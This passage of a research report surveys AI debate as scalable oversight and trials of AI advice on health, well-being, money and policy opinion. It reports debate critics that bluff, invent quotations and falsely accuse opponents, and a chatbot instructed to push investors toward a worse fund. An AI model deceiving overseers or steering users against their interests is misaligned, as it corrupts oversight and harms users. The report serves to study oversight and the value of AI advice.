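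When GPT-4 argued instead of people, debate made no detectable difference to judges' accuracy (78% against 80%). Arguing alone for the wrong answer, GPT-4 misled judges 13% of the time, while human advocates did so 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues think this suggests that debate will become more useful, and lone advocates more dangerous, as models get better at arguing. The comparison between GPT-4 and people is only suggestive, because the researchers added the GPT-4 conditions late in the project and the differences in accuracy were small.

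Debate helps less when the judge can already see everything relevant. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested LLM judges on nine sets of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. On every type of task, judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing one LLM argue for an answer it had been assigned. Compared with no help, debate clearly improved accuracy only on questions about a text the judge hadn't seen, and even there it didn't help the weakest judge. On maths, science and logic questions without a hidden text, the benefit was small or absent. Judges as capable as the debaters did worse after a debate than alone.

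The link between persuasiveness and accuracy was also weaker than in the story experiments. Higher-rated debaters led to somewhat more accurate verdicts on questions where the judge lacked the text, but ratings and accuracy both varied little on the other questions. Higher-rated debaters also didn't clearly gain more from having the right answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues conclude that the earlier result may not generalise well beyond its one set of stories.

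### When a weak judge can use a critic

These were models from 2024 and earlier. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that with newer models, debate could help even when the judge saw the whole problem. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic puzzle and defended it. A copy of the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, other judges heard only the proposer. This comparison is closer to ordinary advice than most because the proposer was defending its own solution, not one the researchers had assigned.

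The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which averages how well they identify correct and incorrect solutions. They also read the transcripts to see how often judges had done any checking of their own before reaching a correct verdict:

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
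| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the Qwen gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Still, the pattern explains some of the earlier failures, since a critic can't add much without knowledge the judge lacks.

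The researchers' essay *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes one case in which the judge accepted a critic's correct objection and another in which the judge dismissed one. In the first, the proposer's code for a programming problem accepted some impossible requests. A judge without a critic tried the sample cases and approved the code. When a critic supplied a small input that should have failed, the judge traced it and rejected the code. In the second, the critic correctly objected that the code gave the wrong result when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that included a special rule for zero, which the code didn't contain, and dismissed the objection.

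Debate helped mainly by making judges reject more wrong solutions. In the successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often, while rejecting correct ones about as often as before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, since further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. If most of the benefit comes from one specific objection, a debate score that measures skill at long exchanges may be a poor predictor of how much a system helps a judge.

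### Judges with opinions of their own

People often ask for advice on subjects they already have views about. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. Either two copies of GPT-4o debated each claim, or a single copy acted as an adviser and argued for an assigned verdict. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after hearing a single adviser. The final version of the study adds claims about climate change, and across the two subjects debate led to accuracy 4 to 10 percentage points higher than a single adviser did.

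Judges often followed a lone adviser even when it was wrong. They switched to its answer 75% of the time when it correctly contradicted them, and 51% of the time when it wrongly contradicted a right answer. The difference, a discernment of 24 points, is close to that of the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments on questions the students felt sure about. Among judges with mainstream views, a right answer turned into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a lone adviser and 8.6% of sessions with a debate.

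Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about them. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. A lone advocate made no detectable difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Debate helped here, but the judges were still not much better than chance on a two-option question, so a win in one of these debates would be only weak evidence that the winner was right.

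Debate had mixed effects on LLM judges in the same experiments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be chance. These judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and more chances to be confused by it.

### Arguments that nobody can check

The theory behind debate assumes that the two sides can narrow a large disagreement down to a small one that the judge can settle. A long argument can prevent this. Suppose a debater defends a false answer with a chain of 50 steps, one of which contains an error, and the judge has time to check five. An opponent who can point to the faulty step solves the problem, but an opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong without being able to say where the reasoning fails. If the judge then picks five steps at random, the chance of finding the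 error is 10%.

Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Elasky and colleagues mention theoretical work on debate rules that would reduce it, but their own experiments used answers that a program could check. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that some questions may lead both sides to arguments too complex for the judge to follow. They hope judges would at least remain unsure in such cases, but their judges tended to be overconfident when they felt most certain.

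A debater can also win by writing at length, without the judge noticing that the argument has become harder to follow. In the maths experiments, critics with no word limit wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was correct. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers deliberately weakened the judge, critics also invented quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the question, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first debater reply restored much of the lost accuracy, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that later rounds made no difference. The results may differ because training had taught the critics in the maths experiments to bluff.

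More debate doesn't always help a weak judge. In the story experiments, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's held steady. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the two models cooperate to find the point their disagreement depends on, instead of each trying to win, and reports an average gain of 12.9% in judges' accuracy. If that approach works better than debate for the people who know least, skill at winning may be the wrong thing to measure for them.

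*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a judge may verify that a claim is true and still draw the wrong conclusion from it, because the debater chose how to frame the evidence. An opponent can object to the framing, but the judge can't settle that dispute by checking a quotation.

### The last speaker and the majority

A judge who favors whoever spoke last, as the LLM judges described earlier did, can undo the benefit of having an opponent. A judge who ends the debate too soon can do the same. In the debates between people, a quarter of the wrong verdicts came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could rebut the other. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and immediately ended the debate, so the other side couldn't answer the argument that had changed the judge's mind. However, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found no significant difference between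 having debaters take turns and having them write at the same time, so the size of the problem seems to depend on the judge and the task.

Using several judges can improve accuracy in some conditions when the judges are people. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts by a weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. In the story experiments, pooling up to six human verdicts and weighting them by confidence raised accuracy from 88% to at least 95%. Such votes help when judges make different mistakes. None of the group methods Carro and colleagues tried significantly improved the accuracy of LLM judges, even in larger groups.

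Discussion can make judges less accurate. Carro and colleagues had panels of three to seven judges talk before deciding. In panels of similar judges, outnumbered judges gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. This happened even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident than the majority. In panels that mixed different kinds of judges, the pattern reversed.

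The danger in these panels came from a wrong majority. A single persuasive model might also lead a group to a wrong answer, but the group-debate test in Dementaviciute and colleagues' comparison was too unreliable to show which models would do this best. The panels mainly give someone seeking advice a reason not to treat agreement among copies of the same model as independent confirmation.

### Advice without an opponent

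When an adviser has no opponent, the pressure that favours the right side in a debate is missing. In the story experiments, judges did better when both debaters were persuasive, which is a reason to hold debates between strong models. But this result doesn't show that the model with the best debate record gives the best advice on its own.

Khan and colleagues raised a model's debate ratings by choosing the most persuasive of many drafts, which didn't teach the model anything. If that model first chose an answer and then defended it to a user, this method would make its argument more persuasive but its answer no more accurate. However, ratings differed most between underlying models, with GPT-4-Turbo ahead, so across a wide range of models a higher debate score may well go along with more accurate advice, though general capability could explain that link.

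However, as in the quiz experiment with Claude, the even split between right and wrong answers makes lone advisers look worse than they usually are. In the COVID-19 study, people ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the lone adviser argued for the truth and 37% when it argued for a falsehood. Reweighting those figures in the same way as before gives:

| How often the lone adviser is right | Judges' final accuracy |
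|---|---|
| 50% (as in the experiment) | 61% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% |

A lone adviser that was right more than about 70% of the time would therefore have matched or beaten the debates, assuming people responded to it in the same way. (The first row is a point above the reported 60.0% because slightly more than half of the advisers in the experiment were wrong.)

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested something close to this by looking only at cases where the lone advocate defended the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the other written questions and 71% of those with images. Judges were about equally convinced whether the advocate was right or wrong.

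They then compared this with debates in which one side defended its own choice and an opponent had to disagree. In the debates, judges caught many more wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. On questions about a hidden text, judges were more accurate overall with the lone adviser. On the other questions, the strongest judge did about equally well either way, and weaker judges did better with the lone adviser. An opponent that must always object will often object to good advice, which may be why Elasky and colleagues got better results from a critic that was free to agree.

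People can also benefit from questioning a single adviser. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), people answered difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable assistant. They did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without help. The assistant wasn't assigned an answer to defend, and people could combine the information it gave with their own judgement. A debate tournament doesn't test how accurate a model's answers are when it isn't assigned a side, or how well it supports this kind of questioning.

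A user who wants the benefit of an opponent can ask a second model to look for mistakes in the first model's advice. The results on code and logic suggest that a single critique may be enough if the critic is better than the user at spotting errors and the user checks what it says. If the critic says a program fails on a particular input, the user can run the program on that input. Checking is much harder for advice about a pension or a career, because the critic may have no counterexample to offer and the user has no test to run.

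## Whether people who take AI advice end up better off

Nobody can check most career or relationship advice in advance, but researchers can follow the people who took it and see how they fare. In a randomised trial, some people get an AI adviser and others get something else, so later differences between the groups are probably due to the advice. The trials described here measure the benefit of advice, but they can't show whether persuasion or debate scores predict it, because they don't report those scores for their advisers and most test only one or a few models.

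### Personal problems and well-being

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran one of the few trials that followed people for weeks. In the trial, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most chose health, careers or relationships and discussed a problem of their own, while a control group talked about hobbies. Everyone answered questionnaires on matters such as mood, anxiety and depression before the conversation, right after it, and two to three weeks later.

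At the follow-up, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. The rate was 62% for very severe problems and above 60% for high-stakes advice, judged by how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse it was. But the advised group was no better off than the people who had talked about hobbies. The groups differed by −0.02 on a single well-being score built from the questionnaires, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Such scores usually have a standard deviation near 1, so even the top of that interval would be a tiny benefit. Straight after the conversation, the advised group had been slightly worse off (by 0.09), perhaps because a problem is a less pleasant subject than a hobby.

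The 75.6% overstates how much the model changed what people did. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed its advice, since it made suggestions about hobbies too. Some participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Nobody recorded what people would have done without the advice. Someone who followed advice to go to bed earlier may have been planning to do so anyway, so the figure is closer to the agreement fraction described earlier than to an adoption rate.

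General well-being is also a coarse measure of whether advice worked. Useful help with a difficult conversation at work might not change a score that covers depression and anxiety, and two or three weeks is too short for most career advice to show results. The trial is good evidence against a large, general benefit from one conversation, but much weaker evidence about whether the advice solved the problem people had asked about. The groups also didn't differ on a narrower question, whether the advice people followed had made them feel better.

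People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. However, the gap was at least as large for advice about hobbies (0.17), so it may only show that motivated people are more likely both to act and to feel better. The trial found no sign of harm either. Between 6% and 8% of participants developed noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety, whichever conversation they were assigned. But a filter replaced any reply it flagged as harmful before participants could see it, and ordinary chatbots may not have one as strict.

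Participants were more likely to follow the model's advice when it had their personal details (77.7%, compared with 73.6% when it didn't), and their well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher, by 0.05. Even with those details, the advice did no more for well-being than the conversation about hobbies.

Newer models don't seem to have changed the overall result. Yamashita (2026), reporting for the Japanese site ITmedia, describes an enlarged version of the trial in which 6,474 people talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B or Gemini 3 Pro. Between 75% and 79% said they had followed advice on a personal problem, compared with 55.4% of the control group, but there was again no lasting benefit. A summary on the Japanese site Pahoo (2026) reports the same lack of lasting benefit for all three models. The models differ considerably in general capability, so a stronger model doesn't automatically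 give advice that makes people feel better, at least on a measure this broad.

Chatbots offered as mental health support have had mixed results. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial among adults who had significant symptoms or a raised risk of an eating disorder. Those who used the chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a year's access to a chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression among new and expectant mothers. People with significant symptoms have more room to improve, and a waiting list is an easy comparison to beat because people on it get no help from the study.

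### Medical decisions by the public

Researchers can measure the value of advice more precisely when the question has a right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in written medical scenarios. Participants chose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a health website.

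When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of the time, respectively. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one roughly 47% of the time.

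The chat records show where the models' knowledge got lost:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Relevant condition comes up in the chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per final answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

The second row is about 26 points lower than the first, partly because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never added more. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

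People then left many correct suggestions out of their answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better at picking out the right conditions than someone choosing from the models' suggestions at random. Because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was relevant, someone who copied down everything the model mentioned would have scored about 69%, well above the control group. (A real patient would get less out of such a list, since most of it would be wrong.)

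The order of the models also changed between stages. Command R+ was the weakest on its own and brought up a relevant condition most often in conversation, but its users gave the fewest relevant conditions in their answers. Three models are too few to test a ranking, and the differences in the second row could be due to chance. Still, these results give little reason to choose among the three based on their scores without users.

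Two common substitutes for testing on people also predicted the results poorly. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams, that covered the same conditions as the scenarios. The models' scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with their help, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, so they used the advice much better than real people did. Their results on each scenario only weakly predicted people's choices of care and didn't predict the conditions people named.

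Critics have raised two main objections to the trial. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, the Stanford researcher Ethan Goh points out that people may ask about their own symptoms differently from made-up ones, and OpenAI says its current models are significantly better than GPT-4o at answering health questions. A trial co-author responds in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer models find the same problems. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites one such result, from a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. But that test used written cases without real users, so it measured the quality of the advice, not whether people can use it. The 2024 figures are not estimates for today's models. The finding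 that strong performance alone doesn't guarantee good results with users is less likely to be out of date, because it depends partly on what people tell the model and what they do with the reply.

### Advice to people with medical training

People who know more about medicine seem to get more from the same kind of help. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model chose the correct diagnosis, and none of the others did.

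Bean and colleagues' participants also had a written case, so access to the facts doesn't explain the difference. Medical students are more likely to know which symptoms to mention and to recognise a plausible diagnosis. The students also had to diagnose diseases that few of them could identify unaided, which left a lot of room for the model to help, while the public's scenarios were mostly common conditions that people could look up.

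Doctors' training doesn't remove the risk that they will follow bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors each answered 16 dermatology questions with a model's help, without being told that some of its answers were wrong. They became more accurate overall but also followed some of the wrong answers. The model was right on about 86% of the questions available for the study. By the formula at the start of this report, people advised by a model that accurate can accept quite a lot of wrong advice and still end up better off.

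### Biased decisions

In *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a British research organisation, tested whether AI advice makes people less prone to well-known errors of judgement. It gave 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States a series of imaginary decisions. One group had no AI help, a second could click for advice from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a third had to message the model before answering. A fourth also had to message it, but BIT had instructed the model to encourage reflection instead of giving answers.

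To measure each bias, the researchers gave each person one of two versions of a problem, differing in a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In one problem, participants had booked a hotel room for a meeting and then heard about a better room that was free. Without AI, the share who kept their booking was 29 percentage points higher among people who had paid a large non-refundable fee than among those who had paid a small one. In the third group, which got direct advice, the difference was 16 points. Advice also reduced anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number seen beforehand. Seeing a high random number instead of a low one raised the median guess at daily births in the United States by 24,000 without AI and by 2,000 with advice. The anchoring result is weaker evidence that advice reduces bias, because the model could simply have told people the right figure.

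The advice made one bias worse. Marketers sometimes add a "decoy", a poor option that makes a similar but more expensive one look like a bargain. In BIT's magazine subscription problem, the decoy had no effect on people without AI, but it pushed people in the third group toward the expensive subscription. When the researchers tried the problem themselves, the model correctly explained that the decoy steers people toward that subscription, then recommended it as the most logical choice. A user could easily have found this poor recommendation convincing because the explanation was accurate.

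Even when advice improves a decision, the benefit can be small. In another problem, a taxi driver could take a route that makes 15% of drivers late or one that makes 11% late. People without AI were 32 percentage points more likely to choose the worse route if the better one had just made them late, and direct advice cut this gap to 10 points. If the whole 22-point improvement came from people who had just been late, it would prevent about 0.9 late arrivals per 100 trips (0.22 × 4).

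BIT acknowledges a serious weakness in these results: only 70% of the people in the third group finished the survey attentively, compared with 94% of those without AI, mainly because waiting for the model's replies took time. The people who stayed may have been more patient and less prone to snap judgements to begin with. The advice also had no lasting effect. All the groups were about equally biased when they later faced two similar problems without the AI.

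### Advice about money

Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment from that year in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose the better one fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference.

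If people would have made the right choice 64% of the time without the promotion, the chatbot turned about 47% of the right choices into wrong ones ((64 − 34)/64), which would be a very good result on a persuasion test. The equivalent figure for Claude in the quiz experiment was about 22%. The two tasks differ too much for a close comparison, but people were notably easy to mislead given that the better fund was better in every case.

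Ordinary chatbots, which aren't instructed to sell a particular fund, may give fairly sound financial advice. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), researchers asked people to write their own requests for advice on saving and investing, then simulated what would happen to someone who followed the answers for life. According to MIT Sloan, the sample was 1,000 adults and the simulated lives ran from age 22 to 89. The advice would have moved most people closer to what economic theory recommends. But the simulation assumes that people follow the advice, so it measures the quality of the advice and not whether people would take it. The advice also depended on what users asked and which details they included, much as the medical advice did.

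### Business advice in Kenya

The clearest evidence that the same adviser can help some people and harm others comes from a field trial by Nicholas Otis and colleagues. They recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya, in trades such as food and car washing, and gave half of them a GPT-4-based adviser they could message on WhatsApp. They report in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that the trial ran from May to November 2023 and that 80% of the owners had never used generative AI.

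*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a trial in which an AI adviser had no detectable effect on businesses' average revenue and profit. But businesses that had been doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have gained more than 15%. If the two groups were the same size, these effects would average to a gain of about 2.5%, which a trial this small could easily miss. The difference between the groups is more certain than the estimate for either one.

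The struggling owners hadn't asked noticeably different questions or received different advice. The difference in results seems to have come from which suggestions they acted on. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) say in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* that weaker performers followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to filter it out. This is another case of the discernment problem, here affecting people's income. If this explanation is right, a more persuasive version of the adviser could have left these owners even worse off.

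### Good, bad and missing reasons

People may filter out some bad advice by looking at the reasons for it. Landes and colleagues (2026) tested this with moral advice on everyday dilemmas. In one study, a model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of the evidence that people were less likely to adopt badly justified advice, so they don't follow AI blindly.

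However, this filter seems weak. Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with no reasons, and in a separate study the model's past performance didn't affect how persuasive it was. People apparently rejected advice that was obviously badly argued and otherwise accepted it if it seemed good enough. That gives little protection against a capable model, which can usually find a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Rejecting badly argued advice also isn't quite discernment in the sense used earlier, because a moral dilemma may have no agreed right answer, and sound advice can come with a poor argument.

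### Ratings of AI and human advice

Many studies of AI advice have people rate it but don't follow up with anyone who took it. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 50 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for help with self-discipline, and compared two popular human replies to each post with replies written by GPT-4o and GPT-5. The raters, who included teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, didn't know which replies came from a model. They ranked both models' replies above the highest-voted human reply, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit.

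GPT-4o also beat GPT-5 on every quality except avoiding flattery, even though GPT-5 is the stronger model on most benchmarks. Kumar and colleagues conclude that higher benchmark scores don't necessarily mean better advice. They may well be right, but their study shows only that raters preferred GPT-4o's replies, and nobody knows which model's advice would have helped the people who wrote the posts more.

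A rating of long-term benefit, like a vote on Chatbot Arena, comes from someone who hasn't tried the advice. In this study, the raters didn't have the problem either. Their ratings can still be informative, because experienced counsellors probably know something about which suggestions people stick to, and a clear, respectful reply is more likely to be used. But raters can also respond to polish, and people tend to trust advice that flatters them.

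The well-being trial provides a rough check on how reliable recipients' ratings of advice are. Participants rated the advice for safety, concreteness and value right after the conversation, and none of these ratings predicted whether they would later follow it. Their stated intention to follow the advice did predict this, and how surprising they found it was a weaker predictor. In the donation experiment described earlier, people found AI advisers more convincing than human ones but gave no more or less to charity.

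Repeated use can also change ratings. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a model on five consecutive days. Changes in how competent and useful people found the model depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it had personal information about them. A rating from someone's fifth conversation may therefore not be comparable with one from their first. In health research, the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found that the evidence on chatbots for self-diagnosis came largely from what people said they intended to do, and rarely from what they did.

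### Which advice helped

Sorted by result, the trials look like this:

| Effect | Who got the advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | Medical students | Correct diagnoses rose from 32.4% to 77.5% |
| Helped | Doctors answering dermatology questions | Accuracy rose, with some reliance on wrong answers |
| Helped | Adults facing three of BIT's four bias problems | Smaller biases with direct advice |
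| Helped | Adults with significant mental health symptoms | More improvement than on a waiting list |
| No detectable difference | UK adults with a personal problem | Same well-being as after a chat about hobbies |
| No detectable difference | New and expectant mothers | Same anxiety and depression |
| No detectable difference | Members of the public choosing medical care | Same accuracy as with their usual sources |
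| Harmed | Members of the public naming medical conditions | Less accurate than with their usual sources |
| Harmed | Struggling business owners in Kenya | Nearly 10% worse business results |
| Harmed | Investors with a chatbot promoting the worse fund | Correct choices fell from 64% to 34% |

Expertise explains part of the pattern, since doctors, medical students and perhaps successful business owners gained from AI advice while less experienced people often didn't. But BIT's participants were ordinary adults, and direct advice helped them with most of the problems. The researchers had given the model the full text of each problem, whereas people in the medical trial had to describe the case themselves, and many left out something important. Advice may therefore help people without expertise when the model already has the facts, though the medical trial's problems were also harder.

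A trial's result also depends on what the AI is compared with. A chatbot that beats a waiting list might not beat a search engine, and the medical trial would probably have looked better for the models if the control group had had nothing to consult. Trials also tend to find larger effects on decisions made right after the advice than on people's lives weeks or months later, because so much else affects the later outcome.

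Greater persuasiveness would have had different effects in these trials. It might have helped people in the medical trial, who left out many of the correct conditions the models had suggested. In the well-being trial, about three quarters of people already said they had followed the advice, so persuading the rest would probably have changed little. In the fund experiment, a more persuasive chatbot would have cost more people money.

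## Whether AI influence resembles informed public deliberation

In the medical trials, doctors could say which answers were right, and in the investment experiment one fund always paid more. Many questions people discuss with chatbots have no answer that can be checked this way. For example, whether the United States should tax large fortunes every year depends partly on facts, but also on values, which differ among informed people. A model can still help someone think about such a question, but judging how useful it is requires another standard. One candidate is how people's opinions change when they learn about an issue and discuss it with others.

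### Deliberative polling as a standard

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it. Organisers survey a random, representative sample of citizens, usually asking them to rate their support for proposals from 0 to 10. They give the participants balanced briefing material, put them in moderated small groups with people who may disagree, and let them question experts from competing sides. They then repeat the survey. Average opinions often change substantially, participants tend to know more afterwards, and on complex policy questions opposing political camps can move closer together.

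*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging an AI system's influence by how closely it resembles the influence of a deliberative poll. People who disagree about a wealth tax might still agree that such a poll is a fair way to reconsider it. Participants hear both sides, and if they change their minds, it is probably because they have heard reasons they accept.

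Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that the standard isn't perfectly neutral. Somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing, and the idea comes from Western liberal democracy. The standard also assumes that a different random sample of people would have changed their views in roughly the same way.

### The DeliberationBench experiment

The benchmark uses the American results of four deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023, with 2,460 participants in total. Of its 65 proposals, 29 concern US politics, such as ranked-choice voting, nuclear power and the corporate tax rate. The other 36 concern how chatbots should behave and come from a forum organised for Meta.

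The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned about three quarters of them to discuss one group of proposals with one of six models. They asked participants to treat the chatbot as a discussion partner and explore their own views. The models' only standing instruction was not to reveal their name or the company that made them, and they were not told to persuade. The remaining participants, the control group, chatted about travel.

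After conversations averaging ten minutes, 44% of participants said the chatbot had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting movement in either direction. (Some of this is noise, since people seldom answer a question in exactly the same way twice.)

For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support with the change in the original poll. The two were positively associated, both for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and for the chatbot proposals (p = 0.01). A p-value is the probability of seeing an association at least this strong if there were none. The control group had no detectable association for either set (p = 0.46 and 0.26), so talking to a chatbot about something else doesn't seem to produce the pattern. But the control group was only about a third the size of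 the main group, which made an association harder to detect.

Hewitt and colleagues show the size of the association only in charts, but it can be estimated roughly from the p-values. If the test treated every proposal as independent, both p-values imply a correlation a little above 0.4, with a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 0.7. At 0.4, if you picked two proposals at random, the same one would have gained more support in both the AI conversations and the polls around 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The true relationship is probably somewhat stronger, because noise in both sets of averages lowers the estimate. But proposals on the same topic aren't independent, so the estimate is less certain than the interval suggests.

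The association also held within groups defined by political party and by initial opinion. But because it compares averages, it can't show whether any particular participant changed their mind as they would have at a deliberative poll, and someone asking for advice presumably cares about their own case.

### Direction and distance

A persuasion score only measures how far people move, whereas the DeliberationBench comparison asks whether support rises and falls on the same proposals as it does after informed discussion. The two can come apart completely, as in this invented example with four proposals:

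| Change in support | Proposal 1 | Proposal 2 | Proposal 3 | Proposal 4 | Average size | Correlation with poll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative poll | +0.8 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.8 | 0.5 | – |
| Model P | +1.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Model Q | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Model R | +2.4 | +2.1 | +1.9 | +1.6 | 2.0 | 1 |

P moves people five times as far as Q, but its shifts are unrelated to those that deliberation produced. R raises support for every proposal, including the two that the poll's participants turned against, yet it gets a perfect correlation because its shifts fall in the same order as the poll's. A correlation can therefore miss differences in direction, so anyone using the benchmark should also check whether each shift goes the same way as the poll's.

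The six real models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout) had very similar effects. They differed significantly on only one of the twelve topics, emissions targets (p = 0.01), and twelve tests of identical models would produce at least one result that extreme 11% of the time. Hewitt and colleagues find the similarity reassuring, but each model discussed each topic with only about 43 people, so the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences. For now, the benchmark can't rank models, so it can't show whether the most persuasive ones have better or worse influence by this standard.

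Participants found DeepSeek accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and gave GPT-5 significantly lower ratings on most qualities. As in the trials of personal advice, how much people liked a conversation did little to predict how it affected them.

### The spread of opinion

Opinions moved closer together in the polls, with the standard deviation (a measure of spread) falling by 0.13 points. After the AI conversations, it rose by 0.11 on the political proposals and 0.10 on the chatbot proposals. The rise was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change in the control group (p = 0.07), so the conversations may not have caused it. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and barely changed after the AI conversations (+0.03), though the researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

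Group discussion and separate chats with an AI can raise average support for a proposal by the same amount but have opposite effects on how far apart people are. Suppose one person's support is 4 and another's is 6. A group discussion that moves them to 5.5 and 6.5 raises the average from 5 to 6 and narrows the gap between them from 2 points to 1. Separate chats that move them to 4.5 and 7.5 also raise the average to 6, but widen the gap to 3 points.

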